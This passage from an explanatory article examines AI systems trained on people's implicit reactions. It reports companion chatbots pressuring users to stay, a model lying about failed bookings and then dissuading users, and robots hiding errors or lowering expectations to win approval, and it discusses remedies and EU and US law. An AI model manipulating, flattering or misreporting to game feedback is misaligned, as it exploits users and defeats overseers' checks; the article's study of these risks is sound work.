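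To test whether the pressure worked, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot they had designed and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even when it wrote that it was grabbing them by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds and sent 1.6 messages.

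Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger helped explain why people replied to the others. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after these messages, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. A system that counted these replies as signs of interest would misread them, and one that learned to provoke them would be exploiting people.

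De Freitas and colleagues did not examine how the companies trained their apps, so the pressure may have come from characters' written instructions or from imitating human drama. But the experiment shows that training for longer conversations would reward that pressure. Users' complaints might not correct the problem. In another of the team's experiments, people who read the "one more thing" message were no more inclined to stop using the app than people who read a neutral farewell.

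### Tests with faces and bodies

There seems to be no comparable experiment in which a system learned continually from people's faces or physiology while researchers checked whether it was serving them or merely changing their reactions. The closest is the sketching program that Jaques and colleagues trained on viewers' expressions, but it went through only one round of training and had few ways to manipulate anyone. The cars that learned from pulses and smiles were not trained to change the people who supplied that data.

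*FRAME VR* (Sribabu, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a film system that responds to viewers' reactions but doesn't learn from them. The system showed 36 women films about filthy restaurants on a headset that tracked their faces. If a viewer's nose wrinkled or her upper lip rose strongly compared with her resting face, a fixed rule called for a less disgusting scene next. If her face barely moved, the rule called for a more disgusting one.

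Of the 54 strong reactions the headset recorded, 21 came during scenes the viewer rated 2 out of 10 or lower for disgust. In seven cases, the viewer said the scene had too little disgust, so the rule would have given her less of what she wanted. Across all the films, viewers complained of too little disgust in 132 of 432 ratings and too much in 92. The rule's errors are misreadings, since a fixed rule cannot learn to exploit anyone. The headset also got no usable reading half the time, and the next scene matched the rule's choice in only 36 of 108 cases.

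Whether the viewers noticed the film responding is more relevant to exploitation. Only four of the 35 who answered thought that any film had responded to them, although the responsive version had changed the order of scenes for 23 of the 36 viewers. Some of those changes came from a backup rule that did not use the viewer's face, and many were small. Still, people may also fail to notice a system that has learned to steer their reactions.

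### Reacting on purpose

People who know a machine adapts to their reactions may also fake them. Cui and colleagues list this among three risks of misusing their system for learning from faces. Their example is a hospital robot meant to move through busy corridors without getting in the way. Someone who always scowled at it could teach it to keep clear of them, which would be worse for everyone else.

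Suppose two flatmates share a robot that starts cleaning in whichever room draws the stronger frown. One minds the mess at a level of 4 and the other at a level of 6. The first exaggerates to 8, and the other notices and responds with 10. Their frowns are now evidence of who is more willing to exaggerate. A robot that learned to discount exaggeration would then underestimate how much a third flatmate, who had never exaggerated, minds the mess.

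People can deliberately change their reactions to influence a system that learns from them, though how often they would do so at home is unknown. Visitors to an Amsterdam museum moved their faces more when they believed a game character was learning from them. Using reactions that seem involuntary only partly prevents this. In one brain-based test for guilty knowledge, people avoided detection by secretly wiggling a toe when they saw irrelevant items.

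People may also hide their reactions, especially from someone with power over them. An employee whose manager receives a daily report on the team's mood has good reason to look cheerful. If the company uses those reports to judge a new schedule, it will conclude that everyone likes it.

The other risks on Cui and colleagues' list don't require anyone to fake anything. A system may work badly for groups that were scarce in its training data. Companies or political campaigns might also deliberately exploit people by recording their reactions to advertisements or messages without consent, to infer their beliefs about sensitive subjects or make the messages more persuasive.

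### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to check reactions against explicit judgments. In the model above, an inspector who checked 100 random tasks would find about 10 errors if the robot had improved, and about 20 if it had only hidden its errors or lowered the owner's expectations. The inspector must be able to see errors that the owner missed, so asking the owner for a rating would not be enough. GPT-4o's users gave explicit judgments, and these made the problem worse.

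Milli and colleagues tried a version of this remedy by re-ranking each user's tweets according to which ones the user said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side, but hostility towards that side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the loss of tweets from the other side. That improvement came from the researchers' own judgment about what a feed should promote, since the users had rated the tied tweets equally. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange.

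Another option is to use a reaction only as a reason to ask a question, as Stiber and colleagues' assembly robot did. This deals well with misreading, because the person can say that nothing is wrong. It does much less to prevent exploitation. If the owner notices only half as many errors as before, the robot asks questions after 7.2% of tasks and learns nothing about the errors in another 12.8%. Rewarding the robot for asking fewer questions would bring back the original problem. Asking about a few randomly chosen tasks as well would be safer, but it would cause some of the interruptions that implicit feedback was meant to avoid.

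Designers could also penalise a system for changing the person:

R = r − λd

Here r is the reward from reactions, d is how far the person's expectations or preferences have moved from where they would have been without the system, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If lowering the owner's expectations spares the robot 7.2 reactions per 100 tasks, a penalty of more than 7.2 points outweighs the gain. But nobody can observe what the owner would have expected without the robot. The penalty also discourages good changes, such as those a language teacher makes in a pupil, and does nothing about hidden errors, because they leave the owner's expectations unchanged. Williams and colleagues mention several proposals for removing the incentive to influence people, but doubt that any is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

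Engineers more often limit how far training can change the model. Han and colleagues' chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often with such a limit in place. Giving hearts less weight helped more. At a third of the weight, hearts rose by 9.7%, helpfulness fell by only 4%, and the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes, although "bye" still appeared in 2.0% of messages. To choose the right weight, engineers need to know which side effects to look for.

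Williams and colleagues tested two further safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter penalised the lie but didn't change the reason for it, which was that users disliked hearing about failures.

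Personal calibration should reduce misreading, since people differ so much in how they react, but only to a point. FRAME VR compared each viewer only with her own resting face, which showed how far her face had moved but not whether she wanted the scene to stop. Sribabu and colleagues recommend asking viewers what they want as well as what they feel. Calibration may even help a system exploit someone. The language model that singled out 2% of its users did so by adapting to each person, and a detailed record of what makes one owner smile would be as useful for flattering them as for serving them.

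### What the law covers

The strictest rule on reading emotions is in Article 5 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats, so it does not apply to software that judges someone's mood only from what they type. It also does not cover detecting tiredness or pain, which the Act treats as physical states. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions from their voices, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' emotions.

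Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, without changing the ban. A separate part of Article 5 forbids manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That could apply to a system that exploits reactions, but a companion app that delays someone's goodbye by a minute might not cause enough harm to be forbidden.

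In the United States, several states protect neural data through their privacy laws. Their definitions differ in ways that matter for the instruments researchers use:

- Colorado (2024) covers neural data as a kind of biological data, but only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person.
- California (2024) covers measurements of both the central and the peripheral nervous system, but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information.
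- Montana (2025) added neural data to its law on genetic privacy.
- Connecticut's law, in force since July 2026, covers only measurements of the central nervous system.

An EEG recording would count as neural data in California and Connecticut. Skin conductance might count in California, because peripheral nerves control the sweat glands, but not in Connecticut. A video of someone's face would not count in either state, even if software inferred the same emotion from it. These laws mostly govern consent, access and deletion, so they would do little to help an owner who had agreed to the recording if the robot then learned to hide its mistakes.

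UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-medical use in children. It is not legally binding, so its effect will depend on what governments write into their own laws.
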